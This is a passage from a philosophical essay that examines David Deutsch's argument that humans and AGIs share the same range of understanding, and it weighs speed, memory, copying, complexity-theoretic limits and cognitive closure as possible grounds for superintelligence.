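*Creative Blocks* sets a stricter standard for AGI than ability across most tasks. A program that lacked even one cognitive ability characteristic of people would not be an AGI, so Deutsch considers any AGI a person by definition. He writes that denying it personhood because it is made of silicon would be racist. In his view, taking away the computer it runs on would be murder, or at least imprisonment or slavery.

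This affects what Deutsch expects from large numbers of AGIs. When Joel Hellermark, the host of *Strange Loop*, asked him about a billion intelligences at Deutsch's level, Deutsch thought that having two might be an advantage. He argued that people are economically valuable because they differ, and that a billion exact copies would all want the same job. He also argued that an AGI would own the computer it runs on, and would have to pay for another one before it could copy itself.

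Neither reason rules out a company whose 40,000 expert-level copies outperform an entire research field. As Deutsch acknowledges in *Creative Blocks*, copies diverge once they have different experiences, and a manager could give each one a different problem from the start. His point about ownership assumes that societies will give AGIs the rights he thinks they deserve. A company might do serious wrong by denying them those rights and still get the research done.

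Deutsch also accepts that people with the same range can achieve very different amounts. He writes that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people, and can do enormous harm. On *Strange Loop* he said that *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals must have had explanatory knowledge, because they made technology that genes alone could not account for. Yet their technology improved extremely slowly for hundreds of thousands of years. He suspects that creativity evolved to help them copy one another's behaviour, and that they rarely used it to improve anything. If so, a mind can be a universal explainer yet explain almost nothing new in its lifetime.

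### Deutsch on current AI systems

Deutsch is enthusiastic about large language models as tools. On *Strange Loop* he estimated that they let him write about twice as fast, and he expected AI to speed up progress greatly, as printing and the internet did. But he said they were developing in "almost the opposite" direction from AGI. *Knowledge creation and its risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of a talk he gave at Cambridge, records the same view, that as a computer program AI is the opposite of AGI.

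Deutsch holds this view because he thinks creativity involves choosing and revising goals. On the podcast, he said that adding 357 to 753 is mindless because the goal is fixed in advance. A gardener has no fixed idea of what the garden should be, and keeps revising it while working. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he describes human thinking as primarily choosing motivations. AI developers usually want a system that reliably pursues the goals it is given, but on his account, making a system better at following instructions brings it no closer to AGI.

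Hellermark asked Deutsch what would be a sign of progress towards AGI. Deutsch answered that it would be a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is, rather than anything in a machine. Programmers could then use that explanation to write a program with that property. He saw no sign of such a theory.

In the same month, Deutsch accepted a different kind of evidence. On 24 September 2025, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, Sam Altman asked him about an imaginary future model, GPT-8, that solves quantum gravity, the problem of combining quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity. The Decoder reports that Deutsch agreed such a result would be convincing evidence of general intelligence if the model could also explain why it chose the problem and how it solved it.

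These answers are difficult to reconcile. If a machine's work and its account of that work can be convincing evidence of AGI, engineers might build an AGI before anyone has a theory of intelligence, and Deutsch would have reason to recognise it. The absence of a theory would then be weak evidence that AGI is far away. Deutsch's answer to Altman does make his own position easier to test, because he names an achievement that would change his mind.

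### Hall and Meadows

Brett Hall, a podcaster who explains and defends Deutsch's ideas, extended the hardware argument to ageing in the interview he co-hosted with Naval. He conjectured that bad ideas are part of the reason adults learn more slowly, which many people attribute to declining brains. Children try everything, he suggested, but punishment and embarrassment, especially at school, gradually teach them to associate learning with shame. If he is right, some apparent limits of the brain come from what people have come to believe, and better ideas could remove them without new hardware.

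Deutsch found the theory plausible but would not rely on it. He pointed out that some people go through the same schooling without being put off, and that Mozart, whose childhood was miserable, kept getting better at music. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if young brains did work better. He considers this irrelevant to universality because a slower brain can still have the same range.

The writer Richard Meadows calls superintelligence "an incoherent concept" in a 2025 essay on his blog, Deep Dish, about why he stopped expecting AI to destroy humanity. He separates three properties that people often combine. Intelligence is the ability to solve a broad range of problems, agency is the pursuit of one's own goals, and creativity, in Deutsch's sense, is the ability to produce new explanations. He considers language models very intelligent, but thinks they lack agency and creativity and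 that current methods will not produce either.

Meadows holds that intelligence comes in degrees but that a mind either has creativity or lacks it, so his claim of incoherence concerns only creativity. Under his definition of intelligence, a machine could solve a far broader range of problems than any human. If it were also far better at solving them, it would be superintelligent under many of the definitions in the previous section.

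Meadows also applied the argument to a machine's goals. He reasoned that because moral ideas are explanations too, an AGI more advanced than humans would be morally better than humans. His readers replied that humans can create explanations and still run factory farms. In Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, Meadows admitted that his position had been confused and now claimed only that an AGI could always explain its goals. One reader had noted that a machine whose only goal was making paperclips could also explain that goal.

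### Equal range and unequal power

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch expects technology to make human thinking faster, to give it more working memory, and eventually to add devices to the brain. But he denies that artificial scientists or philosophers will ever use concepts that humans are inherently incapable of understanding. He concludes that "in every important sense, humans and AIs will never be other than equal".

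The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objected to that sentence in his book *Here Be Dragons* (2016). He argued that even if Deutsch is right about range, humans have many weaknesses now, and the theory does not rule out robots exterminating them. A difference in military power would surely be an important one. In the comments on his blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (2022), Häggström added that if being a universal explainer protected humanity from an army of robots, it would also protect him from losing at chess to Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion.

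An anonymous commenter replied that Deutsch never claimed universality would protect humanity, and complained that the book had omitted the sentences where he grants that machines will be faster. That is a fair defence of Deutsch's theory, and *Creative Blocks* says that a creative person can do enormous harm. But Deutsch's wording gave grounds for the objection. He introduces the passage with science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's prediction that superhuman minds will end the human era, and says that universality rules out "that possibility". Universality could rule out minds with a greater range than humans, but a difference in degree might be enough to end the human era.

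An amateur can understand the rules of chess and, with enough time and help, why each of Carlsen's moves was good. The amateur still loses, because the game has a clock and Carlsen finds good moves faster. Häggström's chess analogy therefore defeats any argument that minds able to understand the same things must be equally powerful, but it doesn't refute the claim that humans can understand anything another mind can.

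Deutsch's main reply on performance is that humans can use the same technology as AGIs. On *Strange Loop*, he said that an AGI that thinks fast is an AGI with a fast computer, and that a human can have a fast computer too. Patel doubted that anyone could expand the speed and memory of human brains so easily. An AGI is already a program, so its owner can easily move it to a faster machine. A human who buys the same machine still thinks with neurons. Thinking at the machine's speed would require a brain implant or a way of copying a mind into a computer, and neither exists in a form that could do this.

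The delay doesn't affect range, but it could be decisive for performance. Suppose an AGI thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, and engineers need five years to bring human minds up to the same speed. In those five years, the AGI would do five thousand years' worth of human thinking. Deutsch doesn't claim that humans would catch up in time, and he told Patel that unlimited horizons don't guarantee getting anywhere.

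Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, the hosts of the podcast *Increments*, debated this with Meadows. Masrani argued that computers already gave people an enormous advantage, and that going from a person with a computer to an AGI would be a small further gain. He added that even a very fast thinker would have to wait for experiments. Nobody knows for certain why humans sleep, for example, and to find out, an AGI would still have to recruit participants and build equipment. Chugg replied that people do most of their creative thinking in their heads, where computers give them little help, so an AGI that did all of its thinking on a computer would be far ahead.

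Meadows sided with Chugg. He still calls superintelligence incoherent, but he now thinks very fast thinking would give an AGI a big advantage over humans, because an AGI that had read every book could do a lot of useful thinking before it needed an experiment. The gain would depend on the subject. On *Strange Loop*, Deutsch himself contrasted a pure mathematician, who could do ten times as much by thinking ten times as fast, with an astronomer, who would still have to wait three years for a satellite's data.

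## What Turing universality does and does not guarantee

Deutsch's claim that only speed and memory limit the programs a brain can run comes from the theorem that any universal Turing machine can simulate any other. The simulation needs an interpreter, a program that reads the other machine's instructions and carries out each one using the simulating machine's basic operations. Genewein and colleagues mention that an interpreter of fixed size is enough, however long the program it runs. Phones run old console games this way, although phones and consoles have different processors.

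Simulation takes extra time because the simulating machine usually needs several steps to imitate one. The delay is modest between ordinary digital machines. A standard result is that a two-tape Turing machine can simulate T steps of a machine with more tapes in about T × log T steps. A trillion-step computation simulated this way takes about forty times as many steps, multiplied by a constant that depends on the machine. The delay can be much worse between different kinds of hardware. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that ordinary and quantum computers can compute the same functions, but that the choice between them can change the running time by up to an exponential factor. Exponential growth means that the work multiplies by a fixed amount each time the problem gets one unit larger.

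The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real system has. A device whose memory consists of three on-off switches has only eight states, so it can't imitate a counter that distinguishes nine numbers, however long it runs. A brain or a data centre has the same kind of limit, but with far more states. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, an online critique of Deutsch, correctly objects that no physical system achieves the idealised universality of a Turing machine. It also argues that radically augmenting people would turn them into a different kind of intelligence. This is less convincing, since adding an external drive to an old laptop doesn't turn it into a different kind of computer.

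A real machine can simulate another only if it can get enough storage for the interpreter and everything the other machine remembers. Deutsch thinks people can always get more storage, starting with paper. Aaronson cites an estimate from cosmology that no observable process can involve more than about 10<sup>122</sup> bits, so there may be a final limit, but it would apply to every mind in the universe.

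In practice, people would run out of time long before that. A laptop that performs a billion simple operations a second gets through a trillion in 17 minutes. A person who did one operation a second by hand, without sleeping, would take about 32,000 years. Even at one error per million operations, the person would also make a million errors, any of which could ruin the result.

### The travelling salesman problem

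Deutsch used the travelling salesman problem to illustrate how speed limits a mind, but it also illustrates how little speed achieves without a good method. The task is to find the shortest round trip that visits every city on a list once. The obvious method, brute force, is to measure every possible tour and keep the shortest. For 20 cities there are about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> tours, counting a tour and its reverse as one. A computer that checks a billion tours a second would need almost two years to check them all.

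A computer a million times faster could handle 24 cities in the same two years, but not 25. Each new city multiplies the number of tours by the number of cities already on the list, so going from 20 cities to 24 multiplies the work by 20 × 21 × 22 × 23, or about 210,000. A 25th city multiplies it by another 24, to about 5 million times the original work.

In 1962, Richard Bellman and, independently, Michael Held and Richard Karp published a much better method, now usually called the Held-Karp algorithm. It relies on the fact that any opening stretch of the best tour must itself visit its cities in the best order, as Dallant and Kozma (2026) explain in *Improved space-time tradeoff for TSP via extremal set systems*.

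For example, suppose a tour starts in city A, passes through B and C, and reaches D. If A-B-C-D is shorter than A-C-B-D, then no tour that starts A-C-B-D can be the shortest, because swapping B and C would improve it whatever came afterwards. With 24 cities, this one comparison rules out 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> tours. The algorithm works up from short stretches to longer ones. For each set of cities and each possible final city, it stores the length of the shortest route in a table.

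For 24 cities, Held-Karp takes about 10<sup>10</sup> steps, while brute force checks about 10<sup>22</sup> tours. A computer that performs a million steps a second could finish Held-Karp in under three hours. The engineer's new computer, which is a billion times faster, would take five months to finish by brute force.

Held-Karp also soon reaches its limits, because the number of sets doubles with each new city. A millionfold speed-up would take it from 24 cities to about 42, but its table would grow from 400 million entries to about 180 trillion. Dallant and Kozma consider exponential memory an even greater practical obstacle than exponential time. They also describe finding a method whose work grows by a factor of less than two per city as a notorious open problem.

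That problem concerns a method that works for every possible list, but many individual lists are far easier. In 1954, George Dantzig and two colleagues solved a 49-city problem by hand, without checking all of the about 6 × 10<sup>60</sup> possible tours. They first solved an easier version that allowed impossible answers, such as several separate loops, and then added conditions that excluded those answers. *Message Passing and Combinatorial Optimization* (2015) places their solution at the start of a line of work leading to Concorde, the leading exact solver.

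Computers have since taken such methods much further. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003. Researchers proved in May 2004 that no shorter tour existed, using the equivalent of about 85 years of work on one computer. But such success is not guaranteed for every list. In *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints*, Vercesi and Buchanan (2026) constructed maps on which both the number of extra conditions and the time Concorde takes grow exponentially.

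### Who finds the method

A universal computer doesn't come with the programs it needs to solve every problem. The first electronic computers were universal in the same sense as today's, but their owners couldn't use better methods, such as the Held-Karp algorithm, until someone had thought of them.

In principle, a universal machine could find any method by trying every possible program, but this is another brute-force search. Aaronson discusses a version that Gödel described in a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann. A computer can look for a proof of a theorem by checking whether each possible string of symbols, up to some length, is a valid proof. If each symbol is a 0 or a 1 and the proof is a thousand symbols long, there are 2<sup>1000</sup> strings of that length to check, and the stars will have burned out long before the computer finishes.

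Gödel wondered whether a much faster search might exist. This became the question of whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. If P equals NP, then whenever a computer can check solutions in polynomial time, it can also find one in polynomial time. Aaronson compares this to a world in which anyone who can appreciate a great symphony could also compose one. Nearly all specialists assume that P and NP are different, although nobody has proved it.

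Time limits matter for Deutsch's argument because he credits a universal explainer with the ability both to create explanations and to understand them. A mind that can recognise a correct proof can also find it by trying every possibility, if it has unlimited time. But finding a proof can take far longer than understanding it, so a mind with limited time may be able to do only the latter. A mathematician may need an afternoon to follow a proof that nobody found for a century.

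AI systems may already have provided an example. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some setting of on-off switches satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three switches. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that, in the worst case, the work required must grow exponentially with the number of switches. This is known as the exponential time hypothesis. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had found a faster method.

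Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had not verified the proof but thought it safe to assume the hypothesis was false. He added that the method gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem. Eurasia Review reported that independent experts were still examining the claims in November.

If the proofs are right, human specialists missed a method for more than 25 years, although nothing about their hardware prevented them from finding it. They could understand it once it was found, as Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali showed when each posted a proof designed to be simpler within days. This fits both Deutsch's view of what people can understand and the forecasters' view that machines may make most of the discoveries. In an interview with AFP, *Shock, vindication, regret* (The Standard, 2026), Impagliazzo said he would have much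 preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind it.

### The Chinese room

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle described a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters, follows the rules, and passes back other characters. His answers are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker. Searle argued that a computer does nothing more than this man does, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

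Many critics replied that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system of man, book and notes does understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't know what the characters meant. Deutsch's view is closer to the critics', because he thinks a person is a running program, regardless of what runs it.

The dispute about superintelligence doesn't depend on which side is right, because both agree that the man himself doesn't understand Chinese. He is in the same position as the woman who works through the alien mathematician's program by hand.

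The story also makes the man's job sound too easy. Aaronson puts the human brain at about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the connections between neurons. If the rule book simulated a Chinese speaker's brain, and the man needed one second for each synapse, he would take more than three million years to update every synapse once. Answering even a short question would require many such updates. People who find it obvious that nothing in the room understands Chinese may be imagining far less computation than the room would need.

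Aaronson gives another argument for how little it means that a task is computable. Suppose two people never need to exchange more than 10<sup>20</sup> bits before one is satisfied that the other can think. In principle, someone could then list every possible conversation up to that length, with a suitable reply next to each. The list would be far too big for the observable universe, but it would be finite, so a Turing machine could use it to hold any such conversation. Aaronson concludes that if computers can never pass for human in conversation, the reason can't be that the task is uncomputable.

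A lookup table does no reasoning when it replies, but with unlimited memory it could say whatever a person could say. So having the same range of possible replies as a person isn't evidence of equal understanding.

### Why universal hardware is not enough

Very simple systems can be universal. One, called Rule 110, is a row of black and white squares that are all updated at the same time, in repeated steps. At each step, a white square turns black if the square to its right is black, and a black square turns white if both of its neighbours are black. Every other square stays the same. Matthew Cook proved that with the right starting pattern and a row of unlimited length, this system can carry out any computation.

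Universal hardware is not enough to understand everything. If it were, a row of squares would understand quantum mechanics, and so would the chip in Deutsch's washing machine. Deutsch also suspects that an ape's brain could run a human mind, yet no ape understands quantum mechanics.

Deutsch avoids this problem by treating the program as decisive in the software half of his argument. But a limited program could run on the same hardware, so he can't use Turing's theorem to show that the program in human brains has no limits.

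A laptop's owner can install a better program in minutes, but nobody can do this with a human brain. Deutsch gave Patel the example of Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin. Deutsch said that Hall's hardware does not stop him, but that he will never want it enough to go through the process of learning it.

Vinge, the science-fiction writer whose prediction Deutsch rejects, made a related point about speed in a 1993 essay. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take about nine hours. The dog might learn a great deal about smells and its owner's habits in that time, but it would be no closer to a theory of heat.

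Vinge used the example of a dog's mind run at high speed to show that a superhuman mind might be more than a fast human one. The example shows that speed can't make up for a missing ability. Deutsch can accept what Vinge says about the dog, because in his view humans have the program that creates explanations and dogs don't. The example would count against Deutsch only if someone showed that humans also lack some ability, and speeding up a dog's mind provides no evidence about that.

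### Whether a large enough difference in degree is one in kind

Aaronson thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to what is computable and too little to what is computable in a reasonable time. Almost every problem that people want to solve is computable. He writes that in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, differences in quantity are usually so vast that they count as differences in quality too. His example is the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

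Aaronson uses evolution as one example of why comparisons of ability must take time into account. A tornado in a junkyard could in principle assemble a Boeing 747, but the expected number of tornadoes needed grows exponentially with the number of parts. Simulated evolution often finds good solutions in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. This difference is his answer to the creationist argument that natural selection could no more produce an animal than a tornado could assemble a 747.

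Aaronson describes the gap between polynomial and exponential growth as a middle ground between small gaps, such as that between n steps and 2n steps, and the gap between finite and infinite. Small gaps depend too much on the details of the technology, while the gap between finite and infinite is too coarse to distinguish tornadoes from engineers. Whether a method is polynomial or exponential hardly ever depends on the computer's design, but it usually determines whether the method is practical. Aaronson acknowledges that there are exceptions, since an algorithm that took 1.00000001<sup>n</sup> steps would be exponential but much faster in practice than a polynomial one that took n<sup>10000</sup>.

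The distinction between range and performance depends on the difference between finite and infinite, so any idea a human could grasp in a finite time is within human range, even if it would take longer than the Sun will last. Aaronson's essay gives a good reason to be dissatisfied with this standard. Someone who is told that such an idea is only a matter of degree away still has no useful information about whether any human will ever grasp it.

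A much faster mind would not necessarily be a different kind of mind. To a complexity theorist, a millionfold speed-up is a constant factor, like the difference between n steps and 2n steps. In a brute-force search for the shortest route between cities, it would let you include only four more cities. The differences Aaronson has in mind come from methods, which people can teach one another. Suppose a child can add only by counting. This takes exponentially more steps than adding in columns, and for two 1,000-digit numbers it would take longer than the age of the universe. Once a teacher explains how to add in columns, the child needs only about a thousand small sums.

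A gap of this size would be permanent only if one mind had a method that the other could never learn, or could learn only in an impossible amount of time. Universal hardware doesn't rule out either case. It therefore seems best to keep "difference in kind" for a difference in range, which Deutsch denies, and to say how large a difference in degree is. A mind that takes twice as long as another and a mind that takes longer by more than the age of the universe are both slower only in degree, but the second would never finish in practice.

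### The advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds. Two are forms of speed, one is a form of memory, and the other three exist because a program can be copied exactly.

| Type | Advantage | What it allows | What people have instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Faster input and output | Taking in several books in seconds | Reading, listening, speaking and typing |
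| Speed | Faster internal processing | Longer or more numerous lines of thought in the same time | Neurons that nobody knows how to speed up much |
| Memory | Larger working memory and more memorisation | Memorising large parts of the internet | Notes, libraries and search engines |
| Copying | Freedom to move between computers | Changing to a faster or more efficient computer, perhaps while running | One brain for life |
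| Copying | Perfect copying | Backing up, starting, pausing and resuming copies with all their memories | Years of education for each person |
| Copying | Sharing experience | Pooling recordings, or the raw results of learning, among many copies | Conversation, teaching and writing |

All six advantages grow as computers improve. People benefit from better computers too, but Genewein and colleagues expect AI systems to benefit more. A scientist with a faster computer gets calculation results sooner but reads them no faster.

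Copying is the advantage most easily overlooked in Deutsch's phrase "speed and memory". Its main benefit is that learning has to happen only once. A country that needs a thousand more doctors has to train a thousand people for many years each, while a company with one AI system as good as a doctor could run a thousand more as soon as it had the computers. Copying doesn't extend a mind's range, because one mind with enough time could do the work of all the copies in turn. It also doesn't fix a bad method, since a million computers sharing a brute-force search would get no further than one computer a million times as fast.

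Copies could also help find methods. A thousand of them could each try a different approach to a problem, and when one succeeded, it could share what it learned with the rest. Human researchers share what they learn through papers and lectures, which is much slower and loses more information. But Genewein and colleagues caution that recordings of what another system did may not contain enough information about cause and effect for a copy to learn how to make good decisions.

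Genewein and colleagues also mention some disadvantages of machines. Brains may be more energy-efficient, because analogue computation can in principle use less energy than digital. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, argues that people form deep, general ideas partly because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine without that limit might never need such ideas, and might not learn to form them. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing seem able to reason with human abstractions, but are unsure whether this is enough. If Lawrence is right, more speed and memory could leave a machine worse at explaining.

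### Limits on any mind

Genewein and colleagues also list limits that would bind a superintelligence, several of which come from physics. No signal travels faster than light, erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy, and a finite space with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information. Bremermann's limit sets the maximum speed of computation at about 10<sup>50</sup> bits per second for each kilogram of computer.

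These limits are so far above current technology that they would hardly restrict a machine with good methods, but a machine with bad methods could still run into them. A one-kilogram computer that had run at Bremermann's limit since the Big Bang, checking one tour for every bit it processed, still couldn't have finished a brute-force search for the shortest tour of 54 cities. Dantzig and his colleagues used a better method to solve a 49-city problem with pencil and paper.

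Other limits come from the physical world. Experiments on living things, economies or the weather have to wait for those systems to respond, unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace them. Building things uses time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are physically impossible. Measurements are never perfectly precise, so even a perfect reasoner would have to make some predictions from incomplete information.

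Complexity theory and logic also set limits. If P and NP are different, no mind can have a polynomial-time method that solves every travelling salesman problem exactly. But Genewein and colleagues point out that such limits often concern the worst case, and that approximate solutions are often good enough. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) gives an example. Since 1976, mathematicians have had a polynomial-time method that always finds a tour at most 50% longer than the shortest, provided that a detour through another city is never shorter than the direct route. No such compromise is possible for undecidable problems, for which no method can give the right answer in every case.

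All of these limits apply to both humans and machines, and the limits of logic are the same for both. This partly supports Deutsch, because no computer could reach a higher level of computation that is closed to people. The other limits leave room for enormous differences in performance. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that these limits also don't make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could do particular things, such as cure ageing or simulate a complete human brain.

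## Whether some explanations are beyond human understanding

The limits of logic and physics apply to every mind, but human minds may also have limits of their own. Some philosophers and scientists think that parts of nature are beyond human understanding, as prime numbers are beyond a dog's, and that a different type of mind might understand them. If they are right, a superintelligence could differ from humans in kind.

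### The case for cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn defined cognitive closure in a 1989 paper on consciousness. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a theory if it can't form the concepts needed to understand that theory. McGinn thinks that some ordinary, natural property of the brain explains consciousness, and that humans are closed to it.

McGinn reasons that people have only two sources of evidence about how brains produce experience. They can observe brains with their senses and their own experiences through introspection. A surgeon sees only more tissue however closely she examines a brain, and she learns nothing about cells by attending to her own pain. Scientists also invent concepts for things they can't observe, such as atoms, but they do so to explain what they can observe. McGinn therefore expects the concepts that explain brain tissue to describe only more physical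 structure, and never experience.

McGinn later proposed a general reason for the failure. In his view, people understand things by breaking them into basic elements and finding the laws by which those elements combine. This works for water, but he thinks conscious states aren't made of brain parts in that way.

*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) criticises McGinn and several others who expect some mysteries never to be solved. The linguist Noam Chomsky considers it a truism of biology that human cognition has limits. Pinker argued in 1997 that there was no selection pressure for human brains to be able to grasp every truth, since our ancestors could reproduce without that ability. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that every finite mind has a built-in structure that makes some thoughts unavailable to it. His argument would apply equally to a superintelligence, although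 different thoughts might be unavailable to it.

Deutsch cited Martin Rees as an example of this kind of view, but Rees's own account is more cautious than Deutsch's paraphrase suggests. In *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding*, an essay against the belief in its title, Rees (2014) writes that "maybe" some aspects of reality are beyond humans, just as Euclidean geometry is beyond other primates. A New Statesman (2010) essay makes a similar comparison, using a chimpanzee and Einstein's ideas, and predicts that people will reach such limits first with very complex systems, above all their own brains.

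Rees anticipates the reply that anything can be computed. He answers that we may not be able to grasp something just because it can be computed. For example, a computer can draw the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate pattern, by repeating one short formula. Nobody could picture the pattern from that formula, although anyone who has learned some geometry can picture a circle from its equation.

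Picturing something is only one way to understand it, and sometimes a proof is better. Early computer images of the Mandelbrot set seemed to show separate specks. In the 1980s the mathematicians Adrien Douady and John Hubbard proved that the whole set is connected, by filaments too thin for those images to show.

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert compares people to a paramecium, a single-celled organism. A paramecium can't answer questions about physics, or even conceive of a question. People might similarly lack a concept as basic as that of a question, and they would have no way of noticing.

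Wolpert also doubts that language and mathematics free people from such limits. He calls language "horribly limited", though it may be the most important mental tool humans have developed. Human mathematics depends on language. Everything people have written in either is a finite string of symbols, and some truths might not fit into that form.

If some truths can't be expressed in any finite string of symbols, a digital superintelligence couldn't grasp them either, because its program and everything in its memory are finite strings of symbols. Machines could have an advantage over people here only if the obstacle were specific to human language.

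Comparisons with dogs, chimpanzees and paramecia show that some minds cannot grasp some ideas. Deutsch accepts this, but replies that we can't infer the limits of a mind that can create explanations from theirs. Two other kinds of evidence are relevant to his reply. One is what people have managed to understand with brains that evolved for other purposes, and the other is what changed between apes and humans.

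### How far tools extend a mind

Boudry and colleagues think arguments for closure treat two different problems as one. In *representational* closure, people can never form an accurate theory of some part of the world. In *imaginative* closure, they have the theory but can't grasp it intuitively.

They illustrate the difference with a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. People can work out how many corners and edges it has even though they can't visualise it. A square moved through a third dimension traces out a cube, and a cube moved through a fourth traces out a tesseract. A cube has 8 corners and 12 edges, so the cubes at the start and end of the move have 16 corners and 24 edges between them. Each of the moving cube's 8 corners also traces out an edge, so the tesseract has 16 corners and 32 edges.

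McGinn writes that the correct theory of mind and brain is inaccessible to the human intellect. Boudry and colleagues object that some of his evidence is only that the subject feels intensely confusing. Quantum mechanics is also confusing, but physicists have an extremely accurate theory of it.

Their main reply is that a human brain rarely works alone. Instruments turn X-rays and gravitational waves into something people can see, writing stores what they would forget, and mathematics lets them reason about things they can't picture. Scientists also divide up the work, so that a community can understand an experiment that no member understands in full. People can combine these aids, and nobody can list in advance which new ones they will invent.

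Boudry and colleagues imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors might have reported that human brains had evolved to deal with slow, medium-sized objects and could never understand curved space-time. Human biology has barely changed since then, but people now understand curved space-time.

Metaphors help make unfamiliar ideas intuitive. Students first learn that electrons orbit an atom's nucleus as planets orbit the Sun, then learn where the comparison fails. The solar system was once a strange idea too, and Newton explained it by comparing an orbiting body with a cannonball fired from a high mountain. Practice also builds intuition. After years of it, physicists can often tell that a quantum calculation has gone wrong before they find the mistake. Boudry and colleagues therefore expect any limit on human understanding to resemble a swamp, where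 each step takes more effort than the last, rather than a wall.

This is a strong answer to McGinn. To know that consciousness is permanently beyond human understanding, he would have to know a lot about consciousness, the human mind, and every tool that anyone might build. The answer is weaker against Wolpert, because he doesn't name an idea that people can't have. The record of past success includes only problems that people were able to state, so questions they could never think of asking would not appear in it, however many there were.

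The appeal to tools also needs a limit on what counts as part of the mind. If an AI system counts whenever someone consults it, then humans can "understand" anything the AI can, and the dispute is settled by definition. Collective understanding raises the same problem, because a laboratory whose members each understand one part of a theory may have all the knowledge it needs, but Deutsch's claim is about what a person can understand.

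Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may be like adding machines and humans like universal computers, which is close to Deutsch's view. They don't claim to have proved that humans have no limits, and they accept that some theories may never make sense to anyone.

### The step from ape to human

In a newspaper essay quoted by Gizmodo, Rees describes self-awareness and language as a "qualitative leap". Charles Darwin, by contrast, wrote in 1871 that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, though great, was one of degree and not of kind. Psychologists still disagree about this.

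Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008) that human and animal minds differ in kind. They think many animals notice how things look and behave, but only humans reinterpret what they see in terms of abstract roles and relations. A person can see that a key is to a lock as a password is to an account, although keys don't look like passwords.

In one of their examples, baboons learned to match a display of sixteen identical icons with another uniform display, and a display of sixteen different icons with another mixed one. The baboons did worse when the displays held only a few icons. Penn and colleagues concluded that the baboons were judging how varied each display looked, rather than grasping "same" and "different". Two icons can be just as different from each other as sixteen can, but a pair looks much less varied.

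In 2011, however, Joël Fagot and Roger Thompson reported that 6 of 29 baboons had learned to match pairs by their relation, choosing two identical shapes to go with another identical pair. They needed many thousands of attempts, so the difference from people remained very large, but baboons no longer seemed to lack the ability completely.

Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi agree with Darwin in *Uniquely Human Intelligence Arose from Expanded Information Capacity* (2024). They argue that evolution increased how much information the human brain can process and share between systems such as memory, attention and learning. On their account, this increase in general capacity was enough to make new abilities possible, so no separate faculty for language, number or analogy had to appear.

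Nested brackets show how this could happen. To check that ( [ ] ) is correctly closed, a reader has to remember the round bracket while dealing with the square one. Someone who could remember only one open bracket would fail however long they looked, but would succeed if they could remember two. In a 2020 experiment, Stephen Ferrigno and three colleagues taught monkeys, young children and adults to touch bracket symbols in order. The children and adults spontaneously extended the nested pattern to new symbols, while the monkeys did so only after extra training.

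Cantlon and Piantadosi say that a difference in degree of capacity produced differences in kind, by which they mean new sorts of ability. Here, a gap that more memory would close counts as a difference in degree, even if it is the gap between a monkey and a mathematician.

Neither theory settles whether another such step is possible. If Penn and colleagues are right, evolution has produced at least one break in kind and could in principle produce another. But a person also needs abstract symbols to describe a Turing machine, so this break could be the one that makes a mind universal, leaving no further step to take. Their paper says only that human minds approximate an ideal symbol system, so those minds might still have gaps.

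The capacity theory gives more support to forecasts of superintelligence. If three times as much brain turned an ape's abilities into a human's, a machine with a thousand times the capacity might have abilities that nobody has thought of. Deutsch can answer this too, since he says people can add capacity. A person who loses track of brackets can write them down. A chimpanzee can't use a pencil this way, perhaps because it lacks the capacity to learn a notation. If so, the threshold that matters may be the ability to use external memory, which humans already have.

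The theory does give a reason to doubt Deutsch's guess that an ape's brain could run a human mind. He told Patel that the ape's smaller memory wouldn't matter, because people never use all of theirs at once. While he was talking, for example, he wasn't using his knowledge of how to play the piano. But an unused skill takes up long-term storage, whereas Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory is about how much a brain can process at once. A person may need all of that capacity to follow one difficult sentence.

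### How many variables people can consider at once

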